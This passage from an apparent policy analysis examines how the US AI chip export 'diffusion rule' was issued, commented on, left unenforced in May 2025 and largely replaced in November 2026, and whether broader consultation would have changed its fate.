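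On 20 January Trump ordered a government-wide pause on new rules, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025). For rules already published, the order only told agencies to "consider postponing for 60 days" the effective date of certain ones, as Vaeth explained in *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (2025), guidance the president's budget office issued the same day.

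Lawyers disagreed about whether the order applied to the diffusion rule. WilmerHale thought it probably did not, because the rule had already taken effect, but saw some ambiguity. Gibson Dunn thought the Commerce Department could use the order to postpone the rule's implementation by two months.

WilmerHale's reading fits the wording better, because the instruction concerned effective dates and the diffusion rule had taken effect a week earlier. Sixty days from 20 January would also have ended on 21 March, almost eight weeks before exporters had to comply, so postponing the effective date alone would not have helped them. The disagreement had little practical importance, because ECRA's exemption let BIS move the compliance date at any time. BIS updated its tally of the country caps on 10 February, three weeks after the inauguration, and the compliance date was still 15 May in mid-April.

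Under the freeze, a BIS rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars was easier to postpone than the diffusion rule, because the car rule's effective date, 17 March, fell within the 60 days. Yet BIS had asked for public comment on the car rule twice in 2024, in March and September, before releasing the final version on 14 January.

For the rest of the period, companies had little idea what the new administration would do. Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's choice to run BIS, told senators in February that he had reservations about the rule and would review it. In March a Commerce Department official said it was too early to tell how the administration would proceed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*.

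### What people told the new administration

The docket had 67 comments when the Federal Register's system checked it on 17 May. That count is a poor measure of how many companies took part, since one submission can represent an entire industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), for example, says its members account for more than 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue.

The association filed on 15 April, a month early, to give the administration time to use its comments before companies had to comply. Besides the drafting faults in the repair and small-order provisions, it objected to the tiers themselves. BIS already sorted countries into groups for other export controls, and the association asked it to use those instead of a new list. It complained that BIS put more than 20 NATO allies in tier 2. The correct number is 19, but the objection still holds. It also asked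 BIS for a clear definition of "headquartered", since that term determined which limits applied to a company.

The association also objected to the yearly small-order allowance, which BIS set in units of computing power equal to about 1,700 advanced processors. Some of the association's members had made their products nearly four times as powerful in two years. After another such increase, the allowance would cover only about 425 processors. The association called the limit already outdated. BIS could have replied that 425 chips with the power of 1,700 pose the same risk, and that it had chosen the unit for that reason. A reply would have made BIS's policy choice explicit, because BIS would have had to say whether it wanted to hold buyers to a fixed amount of computing power or let ordinary purchases grow with the technology.

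Anthropic took the opposite view of the allowance in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April. The company strongly supported the rule and asked BIS to reduce the number of chips that tier 2 buyers could get without review. It put the value of a 1,700-chip order at about $40 million and warned that smugglers could exploit the allowance. It also asked the administration to keep the rule in force while considering any changes, and not to move the deadlines.

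Anthropic said Chinese companies were stockpiling "aggressively" ahead of 15 May and would stockpile more if BIS extended the date. This is the most direct claim that the delay did harm, but Anthropic gave no figures for purchases made ahead of this rule. Its examples came from other controls, including $16 billion in Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 chip before the United States restricted it in April. They make stockpiling plausible but don't show how much of it the 120 days caused. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it develops AI models and wrote that American laboratories were short of chips. Limits on foreign buyers might have left more chips for companies like Anthropic.

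Some organisations wanted to keep parts of the rule. TechNet (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 20 March. It disliked the caps but asked him to keep the exceptions for close allies and for manufacturing, and the flexibility on small purchases. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, accepted that the administration would replace the rule and called for a "strong, streamlined successor" with better enforcement, including technology to verify where exported chips are. It also proposed strict import limits for countries, including allies, that failed to uphold American controls.

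These submissions overlapped despite their different positions on the rule. TechNet and Anthropic both wanted countries to be able to get more chips by signing security agreements with the United States. The rule already provided for such agreements, but Anthropic also wanted countries with strong safeguards to be able to move up a tier, which would have met Poland's main complaint. TechNet and Anthropic both asked for more resources for BIS, and the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had enough staff and money to run the system. Export Compliance Daily reported that the administration had recently decided to cut the bureau's budget for the year by 10.5%.

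### Could later comments make up for the lack of earlier ones?

The argument that comments filed during the 120-day delay could make up for the lack of prior comment is that BIS could still change the text before companies had to comply. No exporter had yet lost a sale because BIS refused a licence under the new caps, and no company had broken the new requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out the gap in the repair provision 30 days before it would have mattered, and for mistakes of that kind, a comment in April was nearly as useful as one the previous autumn.

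Agencies tend to defend rules they have issued, because changing them means admitting a mistake and inviting further demands. But the officials who issued this one left after five days. Kessler had expressed doubts before taking the job, so commenters critical of the rule could expect a more sympathetic hearing than Raimondo's department would have given them on a draft.

But the commitment remained after the officials left, because BIS had published its list of trusted partners. A draft list would also have offended some of the governments left off it, but Washington could have revised it without reversing a decision.

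Companies also had to plan for the rule as BIS had written it. Gibson Dunn told clients in January to start preparing, even if the Commerce Department postponed the rule by two months. The firm expected some businesses in tier 2 countries to need many months to change their contracts and the way they sold data centre services. A company could put off that work under a proposed rule, since a draft might never become law. If it waited under the diffusion rule, it risked being unprepared on 15 May, because the administration had not decided what to do with the rule.

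Comments were due on the day compliance began, which made this worse. If someone filed a comment that day, BIS would have had to read it, decide and publish an amendment before the day ended to spare exporters from complying with the old text. A law-firm note republished on Mondaq suggested that BIS might need a further comment period if it wanted to consider industry's views before implementation. BIS could have avoided the problem by closing comments in March, as it did for two other rules issued that week, on chip foundries and biotechnology equipment, whose comment periods ended on 14 and 17 March. A March deadline would have left BIS about two months to revise the diffusion rule, but companies would have had less time to study a much more complicated text.

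BIS did not have to answer the comments, because ECRA had removed the APA's requirements. Two months after the rule was published, TechNet, a major association, repeated in its letter the December complaint that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, although the published rule left that count to BIS. A written reply from BIS would have corrected the mistake for everyone, or shown that the text was less clear than BIS supposed.

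Commenting after a rule is issued differs from commenting before mainly in what happens if the agency does nothing. If BIS had published a proposed rule and taken no further action, exporters would have carried on as before. Because it had issued an interim final rule, the caps and licence requirements would apply from 15 May unless the new administration acted. Critics therefore had to persuade busy officials to intervene by that date, while supporters only had to persuade them not to. The 120 days gave people a real opportunity to correct details, but left critics of the caps in a weaker position than a proposed rule would have.

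### Why the delay made the rule easier to abandon

If BIS had required compliance from 13 January, it would have been making licensing decisions under the new system for four months by the middle of May. Exporters would have trained staff and collected certificates from buyers, and BIS officials would have settled some of the unclear cases. Some companies might also have had a reason to defend the rule. A cloud provider that had met the security conditions and won approved status would have had easier access to chips than its competitors, and would have lost that advantage if the government dropped the rule.

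During the 120-day delay, companies could use the new exceptions and apply for approved status, and some probably spent money on lawyers and software. But no one had yet needed a licence under the worldwide requirement, and the most expensive security work was not due until 2026. When BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, exporters could continue as they were.

The outgoing officials could have made the rule harder to discard by shortening the delay, but companies would then have had less time to comment and prepare.

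## How the rule was withdrawn

BIS withdrew the diffusion rule in two steps. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, it announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US rules, until BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026. BIS did not publish a draft for comment before either step.

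### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS gave two reasons for withdrawing the rule in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, by then the head of BIS, called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS did not complain that its former leaders had skipped public comment, failed to consult allies or issued the rule in their last week. The diplomatic reason comes closest to a procedural objection, but it concerns the tier countries were placed in, not the lack of consultation.

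BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule, but gave no date for either. The same day it issued three guidance documents, on the risks of using Chinese AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend, on the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and on protecting supply chains against diversion. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* warned that the guidance might trigger licence requirements for some AI transactions.

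The two versions of the press release differed on a legal point. GAO noticed that BIS wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but wrote in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. The Commerce Department used "initiated" in its reply to GAO.

### What a promise not to enforce does

An agency ordinarily has to issue another rule to change a binding one. If it only announces that it will not enforce a rule, people's legal duties stay the same. A company that shipped 5,000 advanced chips to an ordinary Polish buyer in June 2025 without a licence would have broken the regulations as written, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

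BIS could also change its mind, and it did not promise to overlook shipments made in the meantime. A company facing a penalty would have a good argument that it had relied on an official assurance, but few companies would want to test it. In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), one speaker imagined a company citing "something on the website" in its defense against a rule in the Federal Register. "I think it's a really scary place to be," she said. She pointed out that senior officials wanted tougher penalties and had considered allowing themselves more time to bring some cases.

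BIS could have used ECRA's exemption to publish a short rule postponing the compliance date, much as it later did to suspend the rule on companies affiliated with restricted firms. That would have been safer because exporters would have had a legal text to rely on. Two days was very little time to prepare such a rule, but the new administration had been in office since January.

In May 2026, GAO decided that the promise not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, rejecting the Commerce Department's argument that the promise was not final. The department relied on a court test under which an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule.

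GAO also compared the announcement with two earlier cases. In the first, the Education Department eased student loan collection for a year, but borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing, so only the timing of penalties changed. In the second, the credit union regulator used a press statement to stop requiring some credit unions to report their overdraft fee income. GAO thought the diffusion announcement was closer to the second case, because the Commerce Department was acting as if the rule no longer existed. The department had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it harder to present the policy as an internal matter.

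GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, and BIS continued its policy. But later that month BIS had to explain what the policy covered.

### The older requirement that BIS had moved

The most serious confusion concerned a BIS control that predated the diffusion rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the buyer was elsewhere. The control covered, for example, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

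In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement into the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, but left it where it was for a less powerful group. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the later uncertainty to this change. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, companies could not tell whether it had also suspended the older control. On one reading, the Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but could have bought the strongest ones without one.

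BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS wrote that it was still enforcing the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers everywhere, because the requirement predated the diffusion rule. It added that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had "until further notice from BIS".

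NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the guidance as an attempt to close a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies might have been buying the best Nvidia and AMD chips for almost a year, though it is unclear how many they bought, if any. If they did buy any, the way BIS withdrew the rule was partly to blame, because officials drafting a formal rescission would have had to decide what to do with the paragraph that now contained the older requirement, and would probably have noticed the problem.

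The move also made the older requirement stricter. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the original version applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the buyer was based in or owned from one of these places. The paragraph BIS was now enforcing did not require knowledge, so an exporter could be liable for an honest mistake. The firm advised companies to keep applying for licences. A legal note on Mondaq warned that confusion across the industry could lead to accidental violations.

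BIS was therefore enforcing one part of a paragraph in the diffusion rule but not the rest, and exporters needed two documents from its website to tell which part applied. According to Morrison Foerster, it was also unclear whether other parts of the rule that had repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

### The replacement that BIS drafted and withdrew

BIS sent a draft replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The draft was a final rule in the same rulemaking as the diffusion rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). If issued, it would have been the final version of the January 2025 rule, which never had one.

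The draft would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). After condemning the diffusion rule as burdensome, the administration had considered keeping its broadest feature, the worldwide licence requirement. An official told Freifeld of Reuters that the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". As in December 2024, companies learned of a worldwide licensing plan from the press and had no official text to comment on.

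### The interim final rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule on Sunday 15 November 2026 and published it four days later, with immediate effect. The only reasons BIS gave in its summary were that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and that it was now formalizing the rescission announced in May 2025. The first is true of the requirements that were new in 2025, but less than six months earlier BIS had said it was enforcing the older requirement through the diffusion rule's text.

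Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, reports that BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps, the exceptions for close allies and small orders, the system of approved data centre operators, and the control on model weights. BIS kept the manufacturing exception and its jurisdiction over certain chips made abroad. It also restored the earlier licence requirements, which the diffusion rule had merged into its worldwide system, for countries that raised security, missile or arms-embargo concerns.

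The rest of the rule tightened controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or owned from there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 of the processors that the diffusion rule's small-order allowance would have covered. Operators have to add together the processing performance of data centres that work as one system. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

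This control was a considerable change, though BIS called it "a logical extension of existing controls", much as it had described the diffusion rule. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. Companies had built businesses on that position, and BIS narrowed it without publishing a draft.

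The second new control requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the status of countries that tolerated evasion, although it had criticized the diffusion rule for downgrading countries. It is unclear whether American officials consulted the five governments beforehand.

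A third change affected chip factories and packaging companies, which have to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. BIS gave them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer or its parent company is based in certain countries.

BIS was unusually open about who wrote the rule. It said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI, that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This probably makes no legal difference, because ECRA directs the president to exercise export control powers primarily through the Commerce Department, and BIS issued the rule in its own name. It matters more to people who want the rule changed, because they have to send their comments to BIS, which says it did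 not write the rule.

### How the two rules compare

| | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Interim final rule | Interim final rule |
| Draft published for comment | No | No |
| Public release before legal effect | None; BIS released it the day it took effect | Four days |
| Time to comply | 120 days for most new requirements, a year for security measures | None for most new requirements; 90 days for data centres already serving the restricted customers |
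| Comments after issue | Until 15 May 2025, the main compliance date | Until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect |
| Time left in the president's term | One week | Two years and two months |

The November rule gave companies less time to adjust than the diffusion rule had. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit, but the licence requirement applied immediately to new orders, such as one from a Thai data centre company. According to Gayed, the first monthly reporting cycle for sellers using the exemption for American buyers in the five countries began on 1 December, 12 days after publication.

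The complaint about the lack of prior comment is weaker against the rescission than against the new controls. By November 2026, BIS had taken comments on the diffusion rule for four months in 2025 and had announced a year and a half earlier that it intended to rescind it. BIS had neither taken comments on the list of five countries or the 12-million-unit threshold nor announced them beforehand. Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had generally expected some of the changes but not others, and that the unexpected ones would have major implications.

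The administration could defend making the rule effective immediately with the argument Biden's officials had made about stockpiling. If BIS had published the remote-access control as a draft, Chinese companies could have rushed to sign contracts with foreign data centres, and chips could have reached Malaysia before the licence requirement took effect. Political pressure may also have played a part. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The fear of a rush is a better reason for making new restrictions effective at once than for including the rescission in the same rule. BIS had not been enforcing the caps, so nobody had a reason to stockpile before it deleted them.

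### Reactions to the new rule

It is unclear whether the trade associations, companies and governments that criticized the procedure in January 2025 have objected to it again. They have until 19 January 2027 to file comments. John Moolenaar, the Republican committee chairman who urged Biden's officials to go ahead with the diffusion rule, welcomed the new rule as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

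Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators, chip designers and other affected companies to consider raising concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations, particularly about the threshold and the method of adding data centres together. The firm also called "contestable" some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of past arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access to chips.

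American cloud companies have less reason to complain than they did in 2025. BIS has dropped the caps and exempted them, but not their foreign competitors, from the new licence requirement in the five countries.

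## Whether broader consultation would have changed the outcome

Critics of the diffusion rule's procedure often implied that the rule would have lasted longer if BIS had consulted more widely. That claim depends on what kind of consultation could have saved which parts of the rule. Some parts lasted without it, including the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips. The core of the rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips with limits that varied by country, did not last. Wider consultation could have saved that core only if it had led the Trump administration to enforce it after May 2025, perhaps with different tiers or higher caps.

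BIS could have gone about the rule differently in at least these ways:

- Alternative A: BIS publishes the same text in January 2025 as a proposed rule.
- Alternative B: BIS publishes a proposed rule in mid-2024, takes comments and issues a final rule before the inauguration.
- Alternative C: BIS issues an interim final rule on the same day as it did, but American officials consult allied governments first and can adjust the tiers in response.

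### Alternative A: a draft for the new administration

To finalize a proposed rule, Trump's officials would have had to read the comments, settle the text, take it through White House review and defend their predecessors' policy. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, had reservations about that policy and could have let the draft lapse. The procedure some trade associations asked for would therefore have made the rule less likely to survive.

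The nearest precedent is a rule that would make American cloud providers check the identity of their foreign customers. Trump ordered it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The Biden administration, which broadly agreed with the aim, asked for comments that September and published a proposed rule in January 2024, but it still had not issued a final version when Biden left office after four years. If consultation had left the diffusion rule unfinished, Trump's officials would have inherited a policy they disliked.

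The Trump administration did not finish a worldwide licensing rule of its own either. *Washington Pulls the Plug on Its Own AI Chip Export Blueprint*, an article relaying Reuters' reporting, cites a former official who thought the withdrawal of the administration's draft in March 2026 probably reflected internal disagreement over how to achieve global AI dominance. Also having a draft from Biden's BIS would not have settled that disagreement.

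Alternative A would still have avoided some problems. Exporters would not have spent 18 months with an unenforced rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS would not have moved its older licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into a provision it then said it would not enforce. Poland could have contested its place on the list while the list was still a draft.

### Alternative B: starting early enough to finish

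Jake Sullivan said agencies met over eight months to write the restrictions, so they would have begun in about May 2024. To publish a proposal that summer, they would have needed a complete text within weeks of their first meeting. Alternative B would therefore have required an earlier start, probably in late 2023, soon after BIS issued its second set of chip controls.

It was possible to take public comments and issue a final rule within about ten months. BIS first asked for comments on its rule about Chinese and Russian technology in cars in March 2024 and released the final version ten months later. The Justice Department took about as long over a rule restricting transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to China and five other countries. It asked for comments in March 2024, published a proposal in October and issued the final text in the Federal Register on 8 January 2025. Unlike those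 rules, though, the diffusion rule had to sort most of the world's countries into groups, which would have attracted more comments and taken longer to settle.

A final rule would have had no more legal protection than an interim one. ECRA's exemption would have let Trump's BIS repeal it just as quickly, and if BIS had issued it in the autumn, the Congressional Review Act's carry-over provision would have given the new Congress another chance to cancel it. Alternative B's benefits would have been practical, since companies might already have been using the system when Trump took office and BIS would have had months to correct the text.

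Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives some idea of what a corrected text might have looked like. The article appeared five days before BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the basic structure made sense but that the Biden administration had made several mistakes, and it recommended these changes:

- Put the whole EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland in the favoured group.
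- Tell other countries that they can move up a group as part of an agreement with Washington.
- Give India a higher cap, because it was likely to reach the general one quickly.
- Drop the 7% limit on how much of its AI computing power a trusted cloud company could put in any one middle-group country, but keep the overall limits.
- Cut the yearly small-order allowance from about 1,700 processors to about 300, then double it each year for three years.

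The first four changes would have pleased foreign governments or American cloud companies. The last would have annoyed many buyers and sellers, at least until the doubling raised the allowance to 2,400 in the fourth year. The Carnegie Endowment proposed it because a company could set up several shell organisations and collect 1,700 processors through each. A comment period might have produced a better rule by leading to changes that some companies disliked.

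Even after such changes, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would have had to decide to amend the system rather than scrap it, while Nvidia urged him to scrap it. He might have chosen to amend it if several large cloud companies had won approved status by then and wanted to keep the advantage. Publishing in mid-2024 would also have given buyers months to stockpile chips and made the rule public during a presidential campaign, when an opponent could easily have promised to repeal it. Alternative B gave the core of the rule its best chance of surviving, though probably a less than even one, and the surviving rule would have been looser for America's friends.

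### Alternative C: asking the allies first

The effect of allied consultation would have depended on how many governments the administration spoke to. It could not have held talks with all of them. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Biden's officials took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Confidential talks with the European Commission and a few other governments would have been more realistic.

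If those talks had moved the 17 capped EU members, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland into tier 1, roughly 100 of the 120 or so affected countries counted by the European Parliament would still have been outside it. In May 2025, BIS complained that the rule gave friendly countries second-tier status. That complaint would no longer have covered the most embarrassing examples, but it would still have applied to India and the Gulf states. On the day BIS made the complaint, Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia to begin a Gulf tour on which he promoted sales of American AI chips. Even if European governments had approved of the tiers, the administration would still have had Gulf chip sales as a reason to drop them.

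Concessions to Israel and India might have won more support in Washington than concessions to Portugal. The Carnegie Endowment called Israel and India "natural allies of the Trump administration", and the Republican senators who asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule had objected to Israel's placement. Moving Israel to a higher tier would have resolved that objection but not their others.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies the day after the rule's release. According to the transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he advised his successors to keep working with allies and warned against imposing US jurisdiction on foreign-made goods "willy-nilly" when Washington could negotiate instead. He was talking about persuading allies to restrict their own companies' exports, but the diffusion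 rule had just extended US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made AI chips to every destination in the world, as Covington explains.

In ChinaTalk's interview *Jake Sullivan*, the former national security adviser, who had by then left office, described a similar approach to allies on chipmaking equipment controls: "you work with them rather than coerce them". He acknowledged that China had obtained more equipment as a result, and said he could not prove that the long-term benefits were worth it. He thought Trump was testing the opposite theory, that allies would stay friendly however harshly Washington treated them. If Sullivan was right about Trump, allied support for the diffusion rule would have done little to persuade him to keep it.

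The equipment controls also show that allies can join after the fact. The United States acted alone in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan agreed early the next year to restrict their own equipment makers. But Washington asked them to limit sales to China, not their own purchases.

### How comparable rules fared

The federal government issued several other rules on technology and national security between 2022 and 2025. In the table, "months before" is the number of months from a rule's release, or from publication for the bulk data rule, to the inauguration on 20 January 2025.

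| Rule | Public comment on a draft | Months before | Countries covered | Organised opposition | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | No | 27 | China | Chipmakers feared lost sales | In force, much amended |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | No | 15 | China and about 40 others | Chipmakers called them too broad | BIS restored their country coverage in November 2026 |
| Identifying cloud customers | Yes | 12, as a proposal | Foreign customers everywhere | Cloud companies objected to the burden | Still a proposal when Biden left office |
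| Outbound investment | Yes | 3 | China | Investors wanted it narrower | In effect from January 2025; Congress wrote an expanded version into law that December |
| Bulk personal data | Yes | Less than 1 | China and five others | Business groups wanted exemptions and more time | In effect from April 2025 |
| Diffusion rule | No | 7 days | Worldwide | Chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign governments | Core never enforced; mostly removed in November 2026 |
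| Connected vehicles | Yes | 6 days | China and Russia | Carmakers wanted more time | In effect from March 2025 |
| Chip-foundry due diligence | No | 5 days | Foundries everywhere, chiefly to keep AI chips from China | Trade associations, probably | In force; tightened in November 2026 |
| Affiliates of listed companies | No | 8 months after | Affiliates everywhere, many of them Chinese | Chinese government | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

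The table appears to support the critics. Agencies took comments on the investment, data and car rules before finishing them, and all three outlasted the change of president. Two were also midnight rules. The Justice Department published the data rule 12 days before the inauguration and BIS released the car rule six days before it, and the Trump administration let both take effect in spring 2025. The Treasury Department released the investment rule on 28 October 2024, a week before the election, which was slightly too early to count as a midnight rule.

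But each of these rules restricts dealings with a short list of adversaries. Most of the rules that BIS issued without prior comment did the same, and those lasted too. BIS's October 2022 chip controls covered China, and a year later BIS extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries that it thought might pass chips on, including Gulf states and countries in Central Asia. Morrison Foerster notes that those requirements came back when BIS removed the diffusion rule. Trump's officials also kept the controls on China, though they relaxed them for certain chips in January 2026.

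The most useful comparison is with the chip foundry rule, because BIS issued it the same week, also as an interim final rule. It was probably the second rule that the six trade associations complained about in their January letter, since it amended BIS's December controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. It took effect on 16 January, according to Covington, and companies had 15 days to prepare, against 120 for the diffusion rule. Foundries had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise, for example by packaging it outside China and attesting that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

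The foundry rule was procedurally worse, yet Trump's officials kept it, and in November 2026 they made the presumption harder to overcome. They probably did so because the rule did not ration American sales to friendly countries. It also put little burden on big customers, since a foundry could accept an approved designer's word about a chip's performance, and BIS's initial list of approved designers consisted mainly of Western multinationals.

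The administration that issued the affiliates rule also shelved it, for reasons that had little to do with procedure. BIS issued the rule in September 2025 to extend restrictions to companies owned by listed firms, and suspended it that November. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the latest extension of the suspension, to 10 January 2027, to the truce between Washington and Beijing. China made a matching concession by extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, and attributed the decision to trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS said in its notice that it had not considered the public comments on the affiliates rule when it extended the suspension, but would do so in later rulemakings.

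### What nine rules can and cannot show

No rule that combined prior comment with limits on most of the world became final. The cloud-customer rule comes closest, because it would have required American providers to identify customers from every country, but it never became final in Biden's term. All the rules that survived with prior comment were narrower than the diffusion rule, and any of them might have survived without prior comment, so the table does not show the effect of consultation separately from the effect of breadth.

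A rule's breadth may also depend partly on consultation. BIS's proposed rule on connected vehicles covered trucks and buses as well as cars. The final version covered only passenger vehicles, and Estevez told the CSIS audience that BIS was working on commercial vehicles separately because their supply chains were "a little different". If comments tend to narrow rules, and narrower rules tend to last, then consultation could have helped the diffusion rule survive by narrowing it. After a comment period, the rule might have had no caps on NATO members, or no caps at all, which would have removed its core.

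The foundry rule came from the same agency, in the same week and by the same procedure as the diffusion rule, so this comparison is more informative than the others in the table. It is good evidence that a late interim final rule without prior comment could survive under Trump, but weaker evidence that consultation would have made no difference to the diffusion rule, because a narrow rule like the foundry rule may not need the support that a broad one does. The table also includes so few rules, most of them issued by the same administration, that one more example could change the pattern.

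### Why consultation might have mattered

Estevez gave the best evidence that BIS needed outside help. He said that when he arrived at BIS, he had never made a semiconductor and hardly anyone on his team had either. BIS's October 2022 rule restricted chips based on a combination of their processing speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Estevez said BIS realised this was the wrong measure after talking to chipmakers, AI developers and the semiconductor specialists the Commerce Department had since hired. BIS changed the measure in October 2023.

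That year of delay had consequences. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Estevez for CSIS, pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the first threshold had allowed. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that the interconnect measure "didn't make sense" and the administration had "of course" not got every calibration right between 2022 and 2024.

A public comment period might not have caught this mistake. The threshold was too loose, and a company that sold chips to China had no commercial reason to say so. Companies are good at finding where a rule is too strict, as with the diffusion rule's missing exception for repairs. To find loopholes, BIS would have needed comments from independent engineers, rival firms or think tanks. The private conversations that Estevez described may have worked better because officials could ask the questions.

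Consultation might also have reduced the number of opponents. In the letter the National Foreign Trade Council published, the six associations said some of them had worked with the administration on outbound investment, bulk data and technology supply chains (the programme that included the car rule). They wrote that this partnership "has produced better-informed policies and regulations". They attacked the administration in the same letter, so the praise was probably not just politeness. But those rules also cost their members less than the diffusion rule. For example, the Justice Department's bulk data rule, which stops data brokers selling Americans' medical records to Chinese companies, costs chipmakers little.

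Kessler later called the diffusion rule "divorced from commercial reality", according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Supporters of consultation could read this as agreement, since companies shown a draft could have pointed out such problems. The remark would support them more strongly if Kessler had published his own replacement for comment, but BIS sent that draft to the White House as a final rule.

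### Why it might not have mattered

BIS said it was withdrawing the rule because of its effects on innovation, companies and diplomacy. In its account of the withdrawal, the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, cites sustained industry pressure, the treatment of allies such as Portugal and Austria, and the difficulty of enforcing such a broad rule. It does not mention the missing comment period. The Carnegie Endowment described the planned repeal as a reasonable short-term response to pressure, "especially from U.S. companies eager to open up foreign markets".

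The companies that opposed the rule disliked limits on their sales, however BIS arrived at them. An interviewee told TechTarget in January 2025 that Nvidia, AI model developers and the largest cloud companies already strongly opposed the rule. That was too broad, since Anthropic supported it, but it was accurate for the companies with the most chips to sell. Sherman observed in *What Comes After the AI Diffusion Rule*, a column published after the announcement, that at face value the leading companies and the government now seemed to be "on the same page" in wanting to sell American AI products around the world.

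David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the purpose of the rule. The United States Studies Centre quotes him as saying that the rule "made diffusion a bad word", when the spread of American technology should be a good thing. Comments on a draft could have persuaded BIS to fix its definitions or raise a cap, but they would not have satisfied Sacks, who thought Washington should encourage the exports that BIS was limiting.

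Comments would not have given BIS the staff to run the system either. Estevez said that, apart from money for a new office, his budget had been essentially flat since 2010, while the number of licences had at least doubled. The United States Studies Centre found that the average time to process an application had reached 38 days in 2023. A simpler rule would have required fewer licences, and commenters would certainly have asked for one. But any version with country caps would have required BIS to track chips across most of the world, using computer systems that Estevez mocked as outdated.

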